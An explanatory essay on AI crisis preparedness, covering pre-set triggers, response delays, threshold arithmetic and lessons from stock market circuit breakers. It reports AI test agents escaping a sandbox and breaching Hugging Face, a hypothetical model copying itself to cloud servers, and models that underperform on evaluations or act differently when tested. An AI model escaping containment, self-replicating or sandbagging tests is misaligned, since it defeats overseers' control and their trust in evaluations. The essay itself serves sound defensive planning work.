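# Pre-set triggers, emergency powers, contingency plans and standing capacity for faster AI crisis response

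## Where the time goes between a warning and a response

AI crisis preparedness is the work AI developers and governments do in advance so they can act quickly when an AI system becomes dangerous. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) works through three scenarios: a powerful system escapes human control, a foreign state steals one, and users of a publicly released model get around its safeguards and develop a biological weapon.

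Some of the preparation happens on paper. A developer or government can set a trigger in advance, meaning an observable condition that starts a stated action. A legislature can grant an emergency power before anyone needs it, and officials can write and rehearse plans. The rest of the preparation consists of monitoring systems and staff who know how to read them. Stock exchanges, nuclear plants and public health agencies have relied on arrangements like these for decades, and most proposals for AI borrow from them. In *Planning and Preparedness*, researchers at the American institute RAND report a common finding across their work on advanced AI, which is that the tools and plans for a crisis have to exist long before it arrives.

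### Frontier models, evaluations and safety frameworks

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines "general-purpose" as able to perform a wide variety of tasks. A developer trains and tests such a model, and often uses it internally, before releasing it. Danger can appear at any of these stages, including those the public doesn't see.

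Developers can't tell what a model can do from its design, so they run capability evaluations, which test whether it can do a specified dangerous thing, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw without human help. A careless test can make a model look weaker than it is, so many developers promise to draw out a model's full ability when they test it, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the independent evaluation group METR. Many also commit to a schedule of tests during training, before release and after it.

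A frontier safety framework ties test results to consequences. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a typical example, sets two thresholds for each kind of danger. OpenAI will not release a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development. For cyberattack abilities at the Critical level, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards (Fortune, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, 2026). Such a promise is called an if-then commitment, and the ability that triggers it is called a tripwire capability. OpenAI made the promise voluntarily, though the European Union's AI Act now requires frontier developers to adopt a policy of this kind.

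### Warning time and response delay

Warning time is the time from the first detectable sign of danger to the harm. Response delay is the time from that same sign until countermeasures take effect. A response succeeds only if the response delay is shorter than the warning time.

Both clocks start when a sign becomes detectable, whether or not anybody notices it. For example, if the sign is a line in a log that no one reads for three weeks, both clocks have already been running for three weeks when someone reads it.

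In a breach in the summer of 2026, the first warning sign came more than a month before the harm. OpenAI was testing AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, inside an environment that should have kept them off the internet. In late May an internal team saw agents getting out. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop. In July the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code for others. They did much of the damage within 13 hours, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. A defender who started responding only at the break-in had just hours to act.

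Other emergencies may give far less notice. An industrial accident unfolds over hours or days, whereas an AI malfunction could spread across connected networks in minutes, according to *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, an essay on a discussion forum. AI systems that speed up AI research could also leave institutions less time to adapt. Legal and physical safeguards can take years to establish, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives this mismatch as a reason to start now. Planners therefore have to shorten the delay without knowing how fast a response will need to be.

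Developers also have some influence over the warning time. After the breach, OpenAI redesigned its networks so that a single compromise would not give a model access to the internet. A model that has to defeat several barriers should leave more traces, over a longer period, before it can hurt anyone outside.

### The five steps of a response

Specialists already have ways of dividing up an emergency. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sorts earlier work into detection, verification, response and recovery, close to the cycle that American cybersecurity guidance uses. China's Emergency Response Law has four phases, which *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) lists as prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. Both schemes leave the decision to act, and the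 legal permission to act, somewhere inside "response". Those two can eat up a great deal of time, so it helps to pull them out:

response delay = time to detect + time to verify + time to decide + time to obtain authority + time to carry out

This treats the steps as a strict sequence, but in practice they can overlap. For example, lawyers can start work while engineers are still checking the evidence.

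**Detect.** The main problem is that the bodies that oversee AI often lack the technical capacity and information to spot a loss of control, while the developers and cloud companies with the best signals have no obligation to share them, according to *Signals in the Noise* (2026). Models may also behave differently in tests than in use, a problem with current detection methods raised in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025). An agreed threshold helps people know which measurements matter, but someone must still take them. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular government interviews with developers' staff, a hotline run by people who can recognise an AI emergency, and inspectors stationed inside the companies, as in nuclear power. Monitoring also costs money. OpenAI put the overhead of its new monitoring at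 roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models.

**Verify.** A strange log entry may only mean that the model repeated something from its training data or that the logging is faulty. Even a real attack can be hard to trace. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but could not say whose it was. OpenAI identified its own models five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The developer usually has the evidence first and the most to lose from it, which is why *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, an early-stage proposal posted for criticism, would bar a developer from certifying its own account as final. People can decide beforehand which evidence to preserve, what result counts as confirmation, and which outside evaluator gets access.

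**Decide.** On 27 June, OpenAI's staff saw an alert and judged that the evaluation could continue. The company later wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. In the frameworks developers had published by mid-2025, Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Without a threshold, the people on duty have to decide during the incident whether it is serious enough to need an emergency response, and they may disagree. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that disputes over where a threshold lies, or whether a model has crossed it, can block action. Setting the threshold in advance removes the dispute over where it lies, but whether a model has crossed it remains a verification problem.

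**Obtain authority.** This can be quick within a company, but it is still a separate step. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can approve or reject them. A government needs a law. Chatham House, a London policy institute, observes that crises speed up the use of existing mandates and procedures but rarely create new ones. Its researchers recommend keeping agreements drafted and ready. Their example is a US-led amendment to phase down a class of refrigerant gases, which was fully drafted years before countries had the political will to adopt it in 2016. Less is ready for AI. As of 23 November 2026, proposals for emergency shutdown powers existed in California and in the US Congress, but none had become law, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*.

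**Carry out.** Stopping a model on its developer's own machines can take seconds. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes safeguards for models in development. They include a mechanism that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). Once copies of a model are on other people's computers, no such switch exists, and a government would need trained people and working contacts at the companies that own the machines. Mengesha and colleagues tried to rate which government capabilities officials could field in time without specific preparation, and judged that in the vast majority of cases the capability would not be ready. Their pilot covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings each, so it is more a reason for concern than a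 reliable measurement.

### Three strengths of trigger

Triggers differ in how much of this chain they cut out.

The strongest kind of pre-set trigger starts an action automatically. Under OpenAI's November measures, a training job stops if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, without anyone first verifying the alert, making a decision or seeking permission. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic "circuit breakers" for accidents, such as many AI systems interacting faster than people can supervise them, and compares them to trading halts and the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. For a system deliberately trying to escape, he prefers measures that people authorise and escalate step by step, because an opponent adapts to what the defenders do.

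A middle kind of rule starts the action by default unless someone overrides it. OpenAI adopted such a rule in August 2026 and described it in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying activity. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to determine conclusively that the flag is a false alarm. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity. In June, the test continued by default unless someone chose to stop it. If this rule had been in force and the June alert had ranked as critical, staff would have had to prove it was a false alarm to let the test continue.

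The weakest kind only requires people to meet or report. California, New York and the EU all require developers to report certain AI incidents. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, objects that "reporting is not response" and that no US federal plan covers what happens after a system crosses a dangerous threshold. That is fair, though reports do help people outside the company learn of incidents sooner. Required meetings can also follow a regular schedule. An opinion piece in the Oman Observer, *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, proposes that the US government bring AI developers and security officials together every week to review incidents and near misses. They could then discuss incidents that weren't alarming enough to prompt a meeting on their own.

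Chatham House recommends emergency powers that activate automatically under pre-defined conditions, subject to judicial limits and transparency. Officials could then demand data or restrict a system's operation without waiting for authority, but they would still have to decide whether to use those powers.

### A hypothetical timeline

The following case and all its numbers are invented, but it builds on a situation that Mengesha and colleagues use to show what a state would need to know. An unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud computers. The first trace appears in a log on day 0, and the copies will do serious damage on day 14, so the warning time is 14 days.

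| Step | Days, unprepared | Days, prepared | What was ready in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 6 | 1 | A threshold, and staff watching for it |
| Verify | 5 | 3 | A test and a named outside evaluator |
| Decide | 4 | 0.5 | A rule to shut down confirmed copies |
| Obtain authority | 10 | 0.5 | A law that already covers the case |
| Carry out | 3 | 2 | Trained people, contacts at cloud companies |
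| Response delay | 28 | 7 | |

The unprepared government acts two weeks too late, while the prepared one acts with a week to spare. Most of the time saved comes from deciding and obtaining authority, which fall from 14 days to one. Verifying the warning and carrying out the response shrink much less, because investigators still have to run the test, however well they have rehearsed it, and engineers still have to find every copy.

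If the warning time is cut to four days, the prepared government fails too, because verification and carrying out the response alone take five. It could still succeed with an automatic trigger that shuts down suspected copies as soon as monitoring flags them, which would take three days, one for detection and two for the shutdown. But it would be shutting down other people's computers on evidence that nobody had checked.

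### Early decisions rest on less knowledge

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly, so a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed. Pre-set triggers move the decision earlier still, to before the crisis begins, when the people writing them know less than responders will know during it.

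If-then commitments avoid part of this problem, Mengesha and colleagues argue, because they do not depend on predicting when a capability will arrive. But they do require naming the right capability. Britain's pandemic planning centred on influenza and did not anticipate a disease that people without symptoms could spread. Mengesha and colleagues would hedge by investing first in abilities that help in many scenarios. In their pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules they tried. But when they counted only measures that could stop a crisis outright, shutting down deployed systems rose to the top and mobilising institutions fell almost to the bottom.

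How much to decide in advance should depend largely on how much harm a mistake would do and how easily people could undo it. Pausing one test for an hour on a false alarm wastes some computing time. A broad pause is more disruptive because restarting takes longer than stopping. OpenAI halted a large class of research jobs right after the Hugging Face breach, and a significant number were still waiting to resume on 18 August. The most extreme measures on Gruetzemacher's scale include shutting down power infrastructure, which he warns could cut off life-support equipment, so few people would want a log entry to trigger them without a human decision.

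## How to set the level of a trigger

A trigger has to fire before a model is dangerous, because a response takes time. A lower threshold leaves more time to respond but produces more false alarms. Simple arithmetic helps with this trade-off, although most of the numbers in it are rough.

### Allowing for delay

Suppose a capability doubles every T months and a response takes D months. The capability will double D/T times before the countermeasures take effect, so the threshold has to sit that many doublings below the danger level:

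threshold = danger level × 2^(−D/T)

The best-known estimate of T comes from METR, whose researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then give the same tasks to AI models. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes half the time. The horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to METR (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the doubling time had fallen to 3.6 months by November 2026.

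| Response delay | Threshold if capability doubles every 3.6 months | Threshold if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 82% of danger level | 91% |
| 4 months | 46% | 67% |
| 12 months | 10% | 30% |
| 24 months | 1% | 9% |

At the current pace, a government that needs a year to respond has to set its threshold at about a tenth of the danger level, while a developer that needs only a month can set it at about four fifths. A government could plausibly take two years. The newsletter Transformer warned that legislators may be too late if they wait for a model to cross a tripwire and then take another 24 months to pass a law.

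If a model becomes dangerous once it can do a month of expert work alone (about 160 hours), then with a year's delay the trigger should fire at a tenth of that, or 16 hours. The best public models had reached 27 hours on METR's newer tasks in November, so on that assumption the response should already be under way.

The delay also has to include the time between tests. A developer that can respond within a month but tests only every three months may take four months to act, so its threshold falls from 82% to 46%.

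An outdated doubling time can also leave too little time to respond. An official planning for a 12-month response with the old seven-month doubling time would have set the threshold at 30% of the danger level. At the new pace, a model would go from that threshold to the danger level in about six months, half the time planned for the response.

METR's time horizon measurements are less certain than their trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is more than four months of progress at the current pace. A cautious planner would divide the threshold by 2.3 as well, which lowers the 12-month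 figure from 10% to about 4%.

### Why task length is only a stand-in for danger

A time horizon measures how much work a model can do alone, not how much damage it can do. A model that can't finish a long software project might still give a novice useful advice on making a weapon. Time horizons are convenient because researchers have measured how fast they grow, which they haven't done for most direct measures of danger.

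The time-horizon scale is also uneven, but the set-back formula treats every doubling as equal. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how the time a task takes a person relates to its difficulty for a model. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

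A single number also doesn't describe all kinds of work. The research group Epoch AI found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even there, newer models have gone from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. OpenAI's results are similarly uneven. Its agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models), according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

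Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths estimated from benchmarks with what OpenAI and Google measured on their own staff's work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A constant gap would matter little here if the planner measured the threshold and the danger level in the same way, but a difference in growth rate would still matter a lot. Naam argues that OpenAI's real-world figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. If that holds for the abilities that matter for danger, a threshold based on 3.6 months is too low and would fire early, which is a less serious mistake than firing late.

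### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Someone also has to choose the danger level used in the formula. Most developers choose capability thresholds, like OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels. The alternative is a risk threshold, which limits how likely and how severe a harm may be. In American aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours.

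Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that risk thresholds are better in principle than thresholds based on a proxy for harm, because they concern the harm itself. Risk thresholds also put different dangers in the same units, so a company is less likely to guard heavily against cyberattacks while neglecting biological weapons. And a company that has fixed the acceptable risk beforehand can't decide after the test that whatever risk it found is fine.

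Nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between developers, who know what their models can do, and governments, who know more about who might attack. A company that can't move the limit may also be tempted to lower its risk estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest having separate assessors estimate different parts of the risk. For a biological attack, one might estimate how much a model helps an attacker acquire a pathogen and another how much it helps them release it, so that no single assessor controls the final figure.

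They recommend using both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A company or regulator first sets the acceptable risk, then works out which capability would push the risk above it, and relies mainly on that capability threshold when making decisions. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) offers six steps for modelling how capabilities affect risk and tries them on AI-enabled cyberattacks. This approach seems sensible while test results remain more reliable than risk estimates, but few developers appear to have set an acceptable level of risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework 0% for stating its risk tolerance in numbers, because the framework referred only to "severe harm" and did not define it.

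Even a numerical limit needs a baseline if it applies to the extra risk a model adds. A company has to decide whether that baseline includes its competitors' models. Koessler and colleagues warn that if it includes models competitors are expected to release, every company can use the others' recklessness to justify being reckless itself.

### When acting is worth its cost

Responding costs money and delays useful products, so a planner needs to know how likely harm must be before a response is worthwhile. The cost-loss rule is to act when the probability of harm exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would avert:

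act if p > C / L

In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) chooses tripwires on the principle that safeguards should reduce expected damage by more than they cost, counting any benefits lost by delaying or restricting the technology as part of the cost. He considers this a high bar, and looks for threats with a nontrivial chance of doing more than $100 billion of damage or a substantial chance of doing more than $10 billion.

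Suppose withdrawing a model from the market costs $4 billion and would prevent a $10 billion loss. Withdrawal is worthwhile if the probability of harm is above 40%. If the withdrawal comes late and prevents only half the loss, the probability must be above 80%. Slow responders therefore need stronger evidence before acting, and they have less time to gather it.

A cheap, reversible first step lowers the evidence needed to act. Suppose the developer can suspend the model for a week, at a cost of $300 million, while evaluators check whether the danger is real. If it is, the developer withdraws the model and comes out $6 billion ahead. If it isn't, the model goes back on sale. The pause is worthwhile if the probability of harm is above 5% ($300 million divided by $6 billion), so the developer can act on an eighth of the evidence that withdrawal would require. This assumes that the check gives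 the right answer and that restarting is cheap, which has not always been true of pauses at AI companies.

For measures that are cheaper still, setting the trigger hardly requires a calculation. Karnofsky says developers can adopt quick, inexpensive safeguards as soon as a risk seems "even somewhat plausible", and would reserve if-then commitments for expensive ones.

Some regulators are stricter than the cost-loss rule when the possible harm is very large. Under that rule, a loss ten times as large lowers the threshold probability to a tenth. The Dutch nuclear regulator tolerates a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 10 people, but only a 1 in 10 million chance of one that kills 100, a limit 100 times lower. Koessler and colleagues likewise recommend a wider safety margin where harm is irreversible. A stricter limit also stops more harmless models.

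### How much a single alarm proves

The cost-loss rule needs a probability, and an alarm doesn't supply one directly. The chance that an alarm is real equals the number of true alarms divided by the number of all alarms:

chance that an alarm is real = (prior × detection rate) / (prior × detection rate + (1 − prior) × false alarm rate)

The prior is the share of tested models that are dangerous. Suppose the prior is 1%, and a test catches 90% of dangerous models with a false alarm rate of 5%. Out of 10,000 models, 100 are dangerous, and the test catches 90 of them. The other 9,900 are safe, but 5% of those, or 495, also set off the alarm. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, are real. Most of the alarms are false, even though the test is fairly accurate, because safe models are so much more common.

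If every model that failed the first test takes a second, independent test of the same quality, the second test flags 81 of the 90 dangerous models and about 25 of the 495 safe ones. A model that fails both tests is therefore dangerous about 77% of the time. However, requiring two failures misses 19 out of 100 dangerous models, compared with 10 for a single test.

With the costs above, a developer could pause the model after one alarm and withdraw it after two. Allowing for errors in the second test raises the threshold for a pause from 5% to about 9%, but the 15% probability of danger after one alarm still exceeds it. After two alarms the probability is 77%, well above the 40% needed for withdrawal. If the second test raises no alarm, the probability drops to about 2% and the developer can lift the pause.

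The value of a second test depends on its being independent of the first, meaning that a mistake in one doesn't make a mistake in the other more likely. Independence is hard to achieve because two tests of the same model often share a method for drawing out its abilities, an assumption about how an attack would unfold, or a grader. A model that recognises evaluations and deliberately underperforms could pass both. If half the safe models that trip the first test also trip the second, only about 25% of double alarms are real, and withdrawal is no longer justified. Different kinds of evidence help more than repeated tests of one kind. For example, an outside team might watch novices attempt a harmless but equally difficult task with the model's help, while the developer's staff check records of how people actually use the model.

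The prior is a guess too, and it should rise as models improve. If the prior is 10%, a single alarm from the same test is real about 67% of the time. So an alarm that people could reasonably treat as probably false two years ago may deserve a much stronger response today.

### Choosing what to measure

All these calculations require a measurable indicator. The indicators proposed for AI differ in how early they give warning and how easily a company could manipulate them.

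| Indicator | How early | How easy to measure | How easy to game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training starts | Easy | Moderately easy |
| Capability tests | During training or before release | Hard, and harder as models improve | Fairly easy if the developer runs them |
| Incidents | After something has gone wrong | Easy if people report them | Easy to leave unreported |
| Expert judgement | Potentially years ahead | Hard, since experts disagree | Easy, by choosing the experts |
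| Pace of AI research | Before the new capabilities arrive | Hard from outside a company | Easy for simple counts of activity |

**Training compute** is the number of calculations a developer uses to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations, and a US executive order from 2023, since revoked, required reports above 10^26. Developers can forecast the figure before training starts. But it is a poor guide to danger, because better methods produce more capable models with the same computation, and a company can stay under the threshold by shifting computation from training a model to running it. Koessler and colleagues would use compute only to pick out models that need a closer look.

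**Capability tests** measure the danger more directly. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends thresholds specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict. The evaluators would also have to agree on which prompts and tools to give the model, because its abilities depend on both (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026).

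Easy tests are reassuring only while models fail them. Karnofsky therefore proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests anyone could practically run, such as having a model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a chemical weapon. If a model passes, he would assume a strong possibility that it has the dangerous capability. Such tests are expensive, and even ordinary long tests strain evaluators' resources. In January 2026, METR had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the times for the rest.

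**Incidents** are the least speculative evidence, but a trigger that requires a catastrophe comes too late. Near misses and small-scale harms are more useful because their number can rise before a catastrophe happens. However, a company that faces a costly response after a certain number of incidents has a reason to define "incident" narrowly.

**Expert judgement** can cover dangers that no one has a test for, though it can swing quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a guess made in January that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR, where Cotra works, was estimating 12 hours for a new model, and Cotra already thought the guess was much too low. The 95% interval around METR's estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, equal to about 13 months of progress at the current pace. The November estimate of 27 hours came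 from a harder set of tasks, so it doesn't settle how accurate the January guess was, but that guess may have been better than Cotra thought in March.

**The pace of AI research** matters because it can change the doubling time on which the other thresholds depend. Developers can count lines of code and experiments, but staff could inflate both without discovering anything. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers are writing code faster and running more experiments, but that overall progress probably won't speed up as much. Outsiders have even less evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR see internal evidence but redacted most of what METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A regulator that wanted to use research pace as a trigger would need a legal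 right to that evidence and people able to interpret it.

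## Stock market circuit breakers

Stock exchanges stop trading automatically when a share index falls far enough. Nobody has to verify the fall, decide what to do or ask permission. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) reports that more than 30 countries had some kind of automatic limit or halt by 2016.

The idea of stock market circuit breakers came out of the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6% in a day. President Reagan appointed a commission under the banker Nicholas Brady, the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which reported two months later. It argued that trading had stopped in October anyway, because the market ran out of buyers and its systems broke down. It thought exchanges should plan halts in advance rather than depend on "the unavoidable circuit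 breakers of chaos and system failure".

The exchanges adopted their first circuit breaker rule in 1988. It stopped trading for one hour if the Dow fell 250 points, about 12% at the time, and for two hours if it fell 400 points, according to the MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a study by the exchanges with advisers from large trading firms.

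### The present American rule

Today's rule uses the S&P 500, a broader index of 500 large companies. Each morning a central data system calculates the levels 7%, 13% and 20% below the index's previous close. From 9:30 a.m., when the market opens, it checks a new index value every second.

| Fall since the previous close | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. to the 4 p.m. close |
|---|---|---|
| 7% (Level 1) | Trading stops for 15 minutes | No halt |
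| 13% (Level 2) | Trading stops for 15 minutes | No halt |
| 20% (Level 3) | Trading stops for the day | Trading stops for the day |

When the index reaches one of these levels, the system sends out a message and the exchanges halt trading in every share in the country. Options exchanges stop too. After 15 minutes, each exchange reopens with an auction to find a price at which buyers and sellers will trade. Levels 1 and 2 can each halt trading only once a day, so after a 7% halt the market stays open unless the fall reaches 13%.

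CME, the main futures exchange, doesn't receive the automatic message, so its staff still join a conference call and stop trading by hand. This took them about a minute each time in March 2020, and traders exchanged roughly 4,400 contracts in those minutes.

A separate mechanism, limit up-limit down, covers single stocks. It sets a band around each stock's recent price, 5% either way for the largest companies and most active funds, and 10% for others. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes, according to Backpack Learn's *Circuit Breakers & Volatility Controls*.

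### Recalibration after a false alarm and a missed one

The exchanges did not arrive at 7%, 13% and 20% by calculation. They got there by being wrong in both directions.

The first halt, on 27 October 1997, was a false alarm. Trading stopped for half an hour at 2:36 p.m., when the Dow had fallen 350 points, the first trigger at the time. After trading resumed, the index fell another 200 points in 24 minutes, which closed the market for the day. But the 350-point drop was only 4.54%, and the Dow had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, found little sign that buyers were running out.

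The cause was that the threshold was fixed in points, so as the market rose, a smaller percentage fall was enough to reach it. By October 1997, the original 250 points would have been a fall of only about 3%. The exchanges had noticed the problem and raised the trigger to 350 points in January, when that was a 5.4% fall, but within nine months the market had risen too far for that threshold as well. In April 1998 they switched to percentages and set them much higher, at 10%, 20% and 30%.

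Those levels turned out to be too high. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow dropped about 9% and recovered within minutes. Some shares briefly traded for a penny. Even a 10% drop would not have halted trading, because the rule allowed no 10% halt after 2:30 p.m. and the plunge began at 2:32. Regulators and exchanges then lowered the levels to the present ones, extended the hours when halts could apply, and cut the first two halts to 15 minutes. They also introduced the single-stock mechanism.

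### 24 August 2015

The single-stock bands had their worst day on 24 August 2015, when they set off 1,278 halts. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* reported that an SEC commissioner cited an estimate that about 85% of the halts were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares but trade like a single share. A fund is worth roughly what its holdings are worth, so traders need prices for the holdings to value it. That morning the New York Stock Exchange's own safeguards delayed the opening of many stocks, and nearly half of the securities in the funds had no opening trade there, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Fund prices plunged, which set off the halts.

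Late openings in New York can't be the whole explanation, since a large fund that tracks companies listed on Nasdaq, a different exchange, was also extremely volatile. Still, the episode shows how two sensible safeguards can interact badly, because one withheld the prices that traders needed to avoid setting off the other.

### China's four-day rule

After a volatile year for Chinese shares, regulators drafted a circuit breaker in September 2015 and put it into force on 4 January 2016, the first trading day of the year. If the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, moved 5% in either direction, trading would stop for 15 minutes. A 7% move would close the market for the day.

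Both levels were triggered on the first day. The 5% halt came at about 1:13 p.m., according to CFA Institute's *China’s Circuit Breaker* (2016), and the index's loss reached 7% seven minutes after trading resumed. Brokers told Bloomberg that investors were rushing to sell before the second level stopped them from trading (*China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets*, 2016).

On Thursday 7 January the index fell faster, reaching a 7% loss one minute after the first halt, the German broadcaster DW reported. The market closed for the day at 9:58 a.m. (HKEX, *Notification on Circuit Breaker Announcement*, 2016), after about 14 minutes of trading. That night the regulator suspended the rule, effective Friday, according to Mondo Visione's *China Securities Regulatory Commission Suspends Circuit Breaker* (2016). Shares had lost 12% in Shanghai and 15% in Shenzhen since New Year's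 Eve, according to BOFIT (2016), a research institute at Finland's central bank.

Some of that fall would probably have happened anyway, but *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market and made it more volatile. The design also repeated an American mistake. In October 1997, the two US triggers were less than three percentage points apart, and the second closed the market for the day. The prevailing view afterwards was that this may have added to the selling once the first halt ended. The Chinese triggers were two points apart, and the second also closed the market for the day.

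### The magnet effect

Investors who sell faster because a halt is near can trigger the halt themselves. Economists call this the magnet effect and explain it in two main ways.

A 1994 paper by the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam describes how a circuit breaker can worsen a fall in prices. Suppose an investor has to sell some shares this afternoon to repay a loan. Normally she would spread out the sales and meet new buyers as they arrive. If a circuit breaker might halt trading at two o'clock, she sells everything at one. Others do the same, and there aren't enough buyers to take all the shares, so the price drops further than it would have without the circuit breaker.

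That account starts from people who have to trade. Chen and Petukhov's model, which they built with Wang and later Hao Xing, explains why people who are free to wait would rush as well. It has two groups of investors who disagree about how fast a company's dividend will grow. The optimists borrow in order to hold more shares. With no circuit breaker, the price is an average of what each group thinks the shares are worth, weighted by each group's wealth. The circuit breaker closes the market for the rest of the day when

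price = (1 − α) × opening price

where α is the permitted fall, for example 0.07.

While the market is closed, optimists with debts can't sell if bad news arrives, and could lose everything. So they have to repay all their borrowing before the closure, which means selling shares. Only pessimists are there to buy, so the price has to fall to what the pessimists will pay, however little of the total wealth they own. Optimists anticipate this and start selling well before the threshold, which makes the price lower and more volatile and the closure more likely.

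In a hypothetical example, optimists value a share at $105 and pessimists value it at $95. If pessimists own a tenth of the wealth, the share trades at $104 in an open market and $95 at the moment of closure. If they own half, the prices are $100 and $95. The circuit breaker therefore does more damage when pessimists hold less of the wealth, lowering the price by $9 rather than $5.

An important limitation, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge, is that the model contains no panic or confusion for a halt to fix. It can therefore show the harm a circuit breaker does, but not whether the benefits are larger. Its most useful lesson for regulators is that data from before the rule existed will understate how often the rule will be triggered, because investors were not trying to sell before a halt. A regulator who relies on such data may set the threshold too tight.

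### Whether the effect is real

The evidence on price limits for single stocks is mixed. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) reviews studies that found a magnet effect in Taiwan and Korea, meaning that prices were drawn toward the limit, and a study of US Treasury bond futures that found prices tended to turn back from it. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reports a cooling-off effect for Chinese shares.

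*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the model, added a test for market-wide halts using trading data for S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. As the market got closer to a halt, volatility rose at an accelerating rate and sharp drops became more likely (Vereckey, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*). This fits the model, although falling markets tend to be volatile with or without a circuit breaker.

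March 2020 provided the best natural test, when the pandemic set off four Level 1 halts in ten days.

| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
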